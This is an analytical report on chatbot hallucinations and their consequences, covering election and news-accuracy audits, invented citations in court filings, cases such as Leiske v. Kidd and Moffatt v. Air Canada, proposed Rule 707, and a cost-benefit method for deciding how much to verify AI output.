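In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed people genuine answers and answers with minor or major hallucinations. Some participants also saw a warning that the content might be inaccurate. The warning helped them detect hallucinations and didn't significantly reduce their belief in the genuine answers. However, the experiment asked participants to judge accuracy, which someone looking up a recipe or a filing deadline may not be thinking about. Printing the same warning under every chatbot reply also doesn't indicate which replies to doubt.

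A chatbot could instead express doubt about particular answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that people adjust how much they rely on an answer when a model expresses uncertainty. This helps only if the model expresses more uncertainty when it is more likely to be wrong. GPT-4o's stated confidence was nearly constant, so it did not track the model's errors.

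Liao and Sundar gave participants a website for verifying claims, and McVerry reports that such tools can make users more sceptical. Greater scepticism doesn't necessarily make users more accurate, because someone who became equally suspicious of every answer would reject more true claims as well as more false ones. The review of earlier work describes an experiment by Si and colleagues in which a model's help made people better at verifying claims, but worse when the model was convincingly wrong.

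Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make an answer easier to verify, but not if they merely look authoritative. For example, a reader can check a court citation more easily with a link to the paragraph that contains the holding than with a list of ten case names, which only looks thorough.

Some users do catch errors. Massenon and colleagues, also cited in the review, found app-store reviews complaining about invented sources, confident mistakes and chatbots that failed to correct themselves when asked. These complaints come from people who noticed the errors, so they don't show how many others missed similar ones.

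### Answers to voters

Audits measure how often public chatbots are wrong, whether or not readers notice the errors. Elections are a popular subject because many questions have official answers and a wrong answer can cause someone to lose their vote. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study of chatbots' answers about elections, reports that roughly a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily.

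Before the US midterms of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the test covered 151,872 answers about 63 races and found significant gaps between answers in English and Spanish. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), 14% of the October answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven products supplied equally many answers, the other four averaged 7% or 8%, so the overall figure is a poor guide to any one product.

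Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. This objection is reasonable in principle, since programmers who use such an interface often have to switch on search themselves and don't automatically get the instructions that a company adds to its public app. The nonprofit answered that it had got comparable results on Claude's website, which is the right way to settle the matter. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. If so, the October rate applies to a version that voters no longer use, and only a new test can measure the current rate.

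The answers contained 1,571,181 citations, or more than ten each, so a voter who spent a minute on every link would need over ten minutes to check one answer. A single link to her state's election office would be more useful, but States United, a nonprofit that tested ChatGPT and Google AI, found that the two directed voters to official state information less than half the time. Its *AI and Elections* also describes their answers as incomplete and inconsistent, although accuracy was improving. An accurate but incomplete answer can still keep someone from voting, for example if it gives the deadline for registering online but leaves out the earlier one for registering by post.

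The grading rule can affect an audit's results more than the choice of chatbot does. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so more than half failed without containing a factual error. The 36% figure is more relevant to someone checking when the polls close, and the 90% figure to someone choosing a candidate. The 90% figure also depends more on the graders' opinions, because people disagree about bias more than about simple facts.

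The word "inaccurate" can cover different faults. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), expert testers judged about half of the chatbots' election answers inaccurate. In one, Meta's Llama 2 invented a way for Californians to vote by text message. In another, Claude called allegations of fraud in Georgia in 2020 "a complex political issue" without mentioning that official reviews upheld the result. The first answer contains an invented fact that could stop someone from voting, while the fault in the second is an omission.

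An auditor may also get a different answer than a particular voter does. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports on a project by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III to study this. They considered it too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. If the variation turns out to be large, testers will have to vary account histories as well as questions.

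### Rumours and news

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models neutral questions about claims circulating online, both before and after publishing its own check of each claim. It found 39 major errors in five months. Several models treated AI-generated images as real, including a picture of the Earth supposedly taken on the Artemis II mission. Grok and ChatGPT misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as footage of Tel Aviv.

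Publishing a correction didn't always help. Full Fact lists six mistakes that models made after it had written its article, five of which repeated an earlier error. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, kept describing real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. Making models more suspicious of pictures wouldn't solve the problem, because they called real pictures fake as well as fake ones real.

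Thirty-nine errors would be alarming out of 50 answers but minor out of 5,000, so the count alone doesn't show how often the models err. Full Fact also chose claims that its staff thought worth checking, which are likely to be harder than most questions people ask. It questioned the models through developer interfaces, so Anthropic's objection about safeguards could apply here too. The exercise does show that neutral wording doesn't protect a user from such errors.

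NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, deliberately uses wording that isn't neutral. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January 2026 and found that they repeated them more than 28% of the time. As NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains, some prompts ask innocently, others assume that the claim is true, and others imitate someone who wants to spread it. Suppose chatbots repeated the claim in reply to 10% of innocent prompts, 20% of leading ones and 55% of malicious ones. With equal numbers of each, the average would be

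$$\frac{10 + 20 + 55}{3} \approx 28\%$$

An honest user would then face a rate of 10% rather than the average of 28%. The average is better suited to measuring how easily people can misuse chatbots. NewsGuard also publishes only the combined result for all the chatbots, so readers can't use it to choose between them.

In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists graded four chatbots' answers to 100 questions about the news. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The figure was about 45% in a later round, which the BBC ran with other European broadcasters in 2025. Sims's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* describes that 45% as answers with errors, but this doesn't mean they all contained a false statement. In the first round, the journalists graded seven qualities, including accuracy,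 attribution, impartiality and context.

Journalists are well placed to notice when a chatbot distorts a story, especially one from their own newsroom. They also have a stake in the result, because chatbots compete with broadcasters for readers. A stronger design would have people from outside the industry grade some of the same answers without knowing who wrote them.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit that collected 12,600 responses from six chatbots, using news from six regional BBC services. The chatbots did worse in Hindi. Only one of the six services publishes in English, yet nine of the ten most-cited websites were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia was cited most. Foreign sources may report different figures from local ones. They also make checking harder, because a Hindi speaker who opens the link may not be able to read the page.

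### The same question every day

Asking a chatbot a question only once doesn't show whether it always gets that question wrong or only sometimes does. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), fact checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

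Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main misinformation about the more sensitive subjects, such as asylum support. This result is much better than one might expect from Full Fact's August analysis, but the two exercises covered different kinds of questions, and official rules on voter ID are easier to find than the origin of a video that appeared the day before.

Readers would struggle to notice many of the errors. Some models presented old figures or policies as current. Others gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied in all four nations. A Scottish reader could receive an answer that is correct for England, with a genuine government source, and have no reason to doubt it. In a few cases, the answers were also inconsistent over time.

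Daily testing can catch intermittent errors that a test on a single day would miss. Suppose a chatbot answers a question wrongly on 10 of the 70 days. A tester who asks on one random day has a 60/70, or 86%, chance of getting a correct answer and missing the problem, even though about one in seven users who ask during those ten weeks gets the wrong answer.

Grading by hand limits how many questions a team can cover. The Open Data Institute instead compared models' answers to more than 22,000 synthetic questions about public services with the information on gov.uk, the British government's website. Quality varied greatly, with a "long tail" of poor answers. When the researchers gave the models examples to follow, the answers became shorter and less accurate. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the models rarely admitted to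 not knowing something.

A set of 22,000 questions can reveal rare failures that a set of 22 would miss. But synthetic questions may be more complete than real ones. A person asking about a benefit might leave out her age or where she lives, and a good chatbot would ask for the missing details. A test that scores one reply to a complete question doesn't measure whether the chatbot would do this.

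The consumer organisation Which? tested five AI tools on 15 questions about subjects such as money. All five scored higher for clarity than for accuracy. The gap was small for Gemini (70% for clarity, 67% for accuracy) and largest for Perplexity (68% and 58%). These are aggregate marks on a small set of questions, so differences of two or three points mean little. Still, a reader who judged Perplexity's accuracy by how clear its answers were would have overestimated it.

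### When nobody checks

According to the International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly, people follow incorrect automated advice because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. A clearer warning might help people who overlook the signs, but those who defer to the system have seen a reason for doubt and trust the chatbot anyway.

Suppose 1,000 voters each ask a chatbot one question about voting, and 14% of the answers are wrong, as in October. If a fifth of all the voters open the official website, and it always corrects them, then on average

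$$1{,}000 \times 0.14 \times (1 - 0.2) = 112$$

voters are still misled. The number would be lower if people checked wrong answers more often than right ones. The studies of readers give little reason to expect this when the wrong answers are just as fluent.

This is a serious problem for any standard under which an answer is acceptable because the reader can verify it. The view of outputs as unfinished claims, for example, depends on someone to finish them. A voter who reads the wrong deadline and closes the app has acted on a claim that nobody has verified or taken responsibility for. A profession can order its members to check what they use and punish them if they don't, but a company that offers a chatbot to the public has no such power over its users. The company should therefore assume that many of them will act on the first answer, and either make that answer good enough to act on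 or put the official source where they will see it first.

A product's maker can test whether its links and warnings work. It could randomly assign half of its users to see the official link above the answer and the rest to see it below, then ask both groups for the deadline. Counting clicks wouldn't be enough, because someone can open the right page and still get the date wrong.

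## What courts and professions require people to check

Courts can punish lawyers who file a chatbot's answer without checking it. In most American courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and believes the law supports its claims. Judge Castel penalized the lawyers in *Mata* under Rule 11, the federal version of this requirement. Courts around the world have since dealt with many similar filings.

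### Counting false citations

Since April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced false material, usually invented citations. His database held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. It also includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*. The database isn't meant to cover every false citation or every use of AI in court. Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

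In April 2026 Charlotin said that the rate was still increasing. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reported that he had counted more than 1,200 cases by then. By November the trend seemed to have reversed. He had logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

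Part of the decline may just reflect the time it takes to find cases. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, they imply about 1,400 cases by the end of March, up to 200 more than Charlotin had found in early April. More cases from the latest quarters will probably turn up too. The errors may also be getting harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. A judge can spot an invented case when she fails to find it, but she has to read a real case to discover that a brief misdescribes it.

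Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* uses the database to study 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which lawyers had filed the errors. Of the 129 law firms and government offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The software was identified in only 34 of the cases, of which 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved AI tools from Westlaw, a legal research service.

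These figures cover only lawyers who were caught, so they don't show that small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn notes that small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession. If they also file 90% of all briefs, their rate of false citations is no higher than anyone else's. ChatGPT's share may likewise reflect how many lawyers use it.

*Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) reports 111 published decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026 in which judges remarked on cases that nobody could find. There were seven such decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. They involved at least 211 nonexistent cases, and the true number is probably higher because in 54 of the decisions the judge mentioned invented cases without identifying them. In 78% of the decisions, the invented cases came from people representing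 themselves. Macintosh Zheng builds a tool for verifying citations, so he has an interest in the problem, though he doesn't promote a solution in the article.

The British lawyer Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) has 100 entries, 64% of which concern people or companies without a lawyer. Lee warns that inclusion doesn't establish that anyone used AI, and that his percentages can't be used to compare error rates.

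### What the counts leave out

Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, so a count can't be turned into a rate. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes an attempt to estimate this number for four county courts. Almost no complaints showed signs of AI drafting in 2022, but by 2026 over a third of the Santa Clara complaints in the study did. However, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their own estimate using filings from Charlotin's database, where AI use is fairly certain, but filings by people who used AI and checked the result may look different.

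Without the total number of AI-assisted briefs, a count of those with invented cases can't show whether the problem is becoming more common. Suppose people file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 100 contain an invented case. The next year they file 30,000, and 150 do. The count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. The number of people filing without a lawyer has changed too. *Pro Se Automation* finds that their share of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, rose from about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025.

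The counts also miss every false citation that nobody noticed. Both sides may lack a lawyer, or the case may settle before anyone reads the brief closely. Even a judge who spots a false citation may ignore it without mentioning it in her decision. Charlotin thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered", and he is right that the recorded cases are few compared with the volume of litigation, but we can't tell from them how many there are in total.

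The rate of fabricated citations is easier to estimate in science, because researchers can collect all the references in a set of papers and look them up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 hallucinated citations. Since only some of the 111 million references came from 2025 papers, the rate for that year must have been higher than about one in 755. Preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of the hallucinated citations during screening. This kind of audit checks whether cited works exist, so it misses real papers cited for claims they never made.

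### *Leiske v. Kidd*

A Delaware case shows how an invented claim can survive a correction. In January 2026 the plaintiffs in a dispute over legal fees filed a brief that a lawyer had revised with generative AI. Five days later the defendants pointed out false citations, invented quotations and legal propositions that the cited decisions didn't contain. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected brief in which he had removed the quotation marks around the invented words but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

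One of these was *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real 2002 decision. The corrected brief still cited it for the principle that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have a financial stake aligned with the company's. The judge's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026) notes that *Perconti* doesn't contain this principle and concerns someone's use of company money for personal benefit. The citation led to a real case, so confirming that the case existed would not have revealed the error.

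The lawyer insisted the authorities were real and supported his arguments, and complained that the defendants should have raised the errors with him before telling the court. Will rejected both points. She held that lawyers can't delegate their duty to make a reasonable inquiry to a paralegal, much less to an "artificial intelligence program", and ordered him and his firm to explain themselves.

The lawyer who filed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, he had asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, then filed the brief without reading the authorities himself or rechecking the citations after their review. The firm had a written AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, so the court didn't punish it. In November, after the lawyer's clients had already won the dispute over fees, the court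 ordered him to pay $2,500.

Penalties for similar conduct vary widely. The Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for not verifying an AI-drafted brief, while OPB reports that a lawyer in Oregon had to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. In June the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, suspended two immigration lawyers after briefs in their case cited nonexistent decisions, which were later defended as typos. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers from one case because both sides had filed invented citations.

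Judges often object as much to what happens after someone spots an error as to the error itself. The failure in *Leiske*, as in *Mata*, was in the step that Reynolds calls uptake. Brinsa also describes a federal government lawyer who blamed invented quotations on a draft filed by mistake and didn't disclose that they came from an AI platform.

### Whose words the law takes them to be

Courts punish the lawyer who signs a faulty brief because her signature makes it her own statement. It is less clear how the law should treat an output that nobody signed.

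Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website in 2022, after a grandmother's death, to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund and later suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

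The tribunal in effect treated the reply as a proxy assertion by the airline. That is reasonable when an airline's chatbot answers questions about the airline's own fares, since the airline sets the policy and can correct the chatbot. The same reasoning is harder to apply to ChatGPT's claims about *Varghese*, and a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT generated a false claim that a lawsuit accused him of embezzling money. The lawsuit didn't involve him. Defamation requires a statement that a reasonable reader could take as fact, and a Georgia court ruled that a reader couldn't have done so in these circumstances. ChatGPT had displayed a message that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Frederick Riehl, the journalist who received the claim,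 soon established that it was false. The court also found that Walters hadn't shown negligence or any damages, so OpenAI would have won even if a reasonable reader could have taken the claim as fact.

Riehl was unusually well placed to check ChatGPT's answer because he had the real complaint. Someone who asked about Walters without it could easily have believed the answer, as Schwartz believed what ChatGPT told him about *Varghese*. A general warning attached to every answer would be a weak reason to decide a case involving such a reader the same way.

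Each case concerns one false statement that affected one person. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell worry more about "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers that contain small inaccuracies, oversimplifications or biases. Each answer may do too little harm for anyone to sue, but together such answers could damage a society's shared knowledge. Wachter and her colleagues find that existing European duties to tell the truth apply only to certain sectors and bodies, and propose a legal duty on providers to build models that tell the truth, developed through open and democratic processes.

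The proposal is more workable as a duty about method, because no provider can promise that every answer will be true, and a government that enforced such a promise would have to decide disputed questions. A regulator could require a company to publish error rates by subject, or to show that its model declines to answer when it lacks support, without ruling on each answer. This duty would still not cover one-sided answers that contain no false claim, which are part of the problem Wachter and colleagues describe.

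### Proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, experts who testify must show that their opinions rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. An expert who uses AI must meet this standard, but it isn't clear that someone who merely ran a facial recognition program must too. The courts have considered a rule, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, that would treat AI output offered without an expert as a computed result and hold it to the same standard.

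Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains why the committee didn't rely on the hearsay rule, the usual rule for second-hand statements. Courts distrust hearsay because the other side can't question the person who made the statement. The remedy is cross-examination, but nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A user can question a chatbot, but the experiments on models' stated reasons suggest that its replies would be a poor substitute for testimony under cross-examination.

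Some public commenters wanted parties to prove reliability through an expert in every case, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. The revised draft requires notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. It accepts other proof only in exceptional circumstances. For a language model, preferring expert testimony to test results seems backwards, because a test on several hundred similar questions would give the judge a better basis for deciding whether to believe the output than an expert's general account of training.

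Proposed Rule 707 won't take effect soon. The committee decided in May 2026 not to recommend it yet, and in June the body above the committee sent the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start more than three years away. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association calls the rule redundant because existing rules on experts already cover computer analysis. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. Even if adopted, the rule would cover evidence about the facts of a dispute, not legal argument such as a citation in a brief, so *Varghese* would still fall under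 Rule 11.

### Disclosure, vouching and bans

Journals, conferences and online forums can refuse to publish work, though they can't fine anyone, and some began by banning AI-generated text. In January 2023 the journal *Science* prohibited text generated by ChatGPT, and ICML, a machine-learning conference, prohibited papers containing text generated by a language model, except as part of an experiment. ICML still let authors use models to polish their own writing. Later that year, *Science* replaced its ban with a request that authors disclose their use of AI. Bans remain where the purpose of the work is the writing itself. Berkeley Law, for example, now bars AI for most coursework, according to Hicks.

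A ban is difficult to enforce when a detector's result depends so heavily on its settings. It also doesn't rule out false references, the fault that matters most to a reader, because a person can write them without any help.

Disclosure requirements are now common. *Nature* has asked authors since 2023 to document their use of language models, and the conference ICLR required disclosure for its 2026 papers. Ontario goes further and requires parties to certify that every case they cite is authentic. Macintosh Zheng objects that "disclosure is not verification". From a disclosure, a judge learns that someone used AI but not whether the citations are real. Someone who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases will also sign a false certificate in good faith. The objection is strongest for people without lawyers. A form with the name of a free lookup site and a space for a link to each decision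 would help them more than one with only a signature line.

Other rules require a named person to vouch for the text. *Nature* doesn't accept a language model as an author, because an author has to be accountable for the work. ICLR held authors responsible for whatever a model contributed to their papers. In March 2025 the forum LessWrong, where TsviBT's essay appeared, adopted a policy that people who write with AI should include nothing they haven't verified or don't understand, and should spend at least a minute on every 50 words. A 2,000-word post would take at least 40 minutes. That is a useful minimum for reading and editing, although one unfamiliar court decision could easily take as long.

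Vouching is the most useful of the three because it gives readers someone to question, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the text. The lawyer in *Leiske* had vouched for his brief, and his firm had a policy and a training programme, but nobody had compared the final text with the cases it cited.

### How much checking is enough

The rules have a common core despite their differences. One identifiable person answers for the text, and she has compared it with something other than the model. They don't say how much effort each claim deserves. A simple way to decide is to make a check when

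$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal this, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and looking up a citation takes five minutes, so the cost of a check, c, is $25. If 2% of a tool's citations are invented, a lookup catches 90% of them, and relying on one would cost her $2,500, the check is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × $2,500 = $45, so she should do it. If she only wants a lead for further reading and a bad one would waste $50 of her time, the check is worth 90 cents, so she can skip it and start reading. For a filing, she has a duty to inquire regardless of this calculation, and the damage to her client and her reputation is often greater than any fine.

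The person responsible for the text first identifies what it is for, then picks out the claims that this purpose depends on. They begin with the quickest check and stop when a claim fails. Hicks lists four kinds of mistake in AI-drafted legal work, each needing a different check. The table applies these checks to the court citation, and the times are rough guesses.

| Check | Mistake it catches | Time per citation | For a research lead | For deciding on a settlement | For a signed brief |
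|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the citation | The case doesn't exist | A minute or so | When she starts reading | Yes | Yes |
| Find any quotation and read the passage around it | The case doesn't say this | Ten minutes or more | No | Yes | Yes |
| Search for later decisions about the case | A court has overturned it | A few minutes with a paid service | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ask a lawyer who knows the dispute | The argument hurts the client | An hour or more | No | Yes, if she can | Yes |

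People can do the first check for free on CourtListener, a website run by the nonprofit Free Law Project that finds the decision a citation points to. A related service for programmers matches all the citations in a brief against more than 18 million citations. Hicks stresses that the tool doesn't test whether a case supports the point, which "still takes a careful read". The last check matters because, in research she describes, even the strongest models sometimes wrote concessions that the client didn't need to make.

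If the user had looked up *Varghese*, she would have found a different case on the cited page and could have stopped there, without needing a theory of testimony or asking ChatGPT again. If the chatbot had given her *Perconti* instead, it would have passed the first check and failed the second. If the chatbot had named a real case and then apologised for inventing it, looking up the case would have shown her that it was real and the apology was wrong.

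The user who is about to turn down a settlement may have no lawyer and no subscription to a service that tracks later decisions. She can still make the first two checks. For the third, she can search for the case name and read what later courts wrote about it, though she might miss a relevant decision. If she can't complete a check, she should rely less on the claim and, for instance, get an hour of legal advice before she refuses the offer.

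Some important claims are hard to check, such as a statement that no court has ever decided a point. A lawyer can narrow that to a statement she can defend, which is that she searched a named database up to a certain date and found no decision.

Spot checks save less work than they seem to because they can easily miss errors. If 5 of the 100 citations in a long report are false, someone who checks ten at random will find nothing wrong about 58% of the time. A clean sample can be enough for reading notes, but a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for all 100 citations.

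*Leiske* suggests two further precautions. The first is to do the final check after the model's last edit. The lawyer had used AI to condense arguments as well as to draft them, and condensing can change what a sentence claims about a case. The second is to read the source before correcting a sentence that fails a check. A lawyer who opened *Perconti* would have seen that changing the punctuation could not fix the sentence, and would have had to find another case or drop the point.
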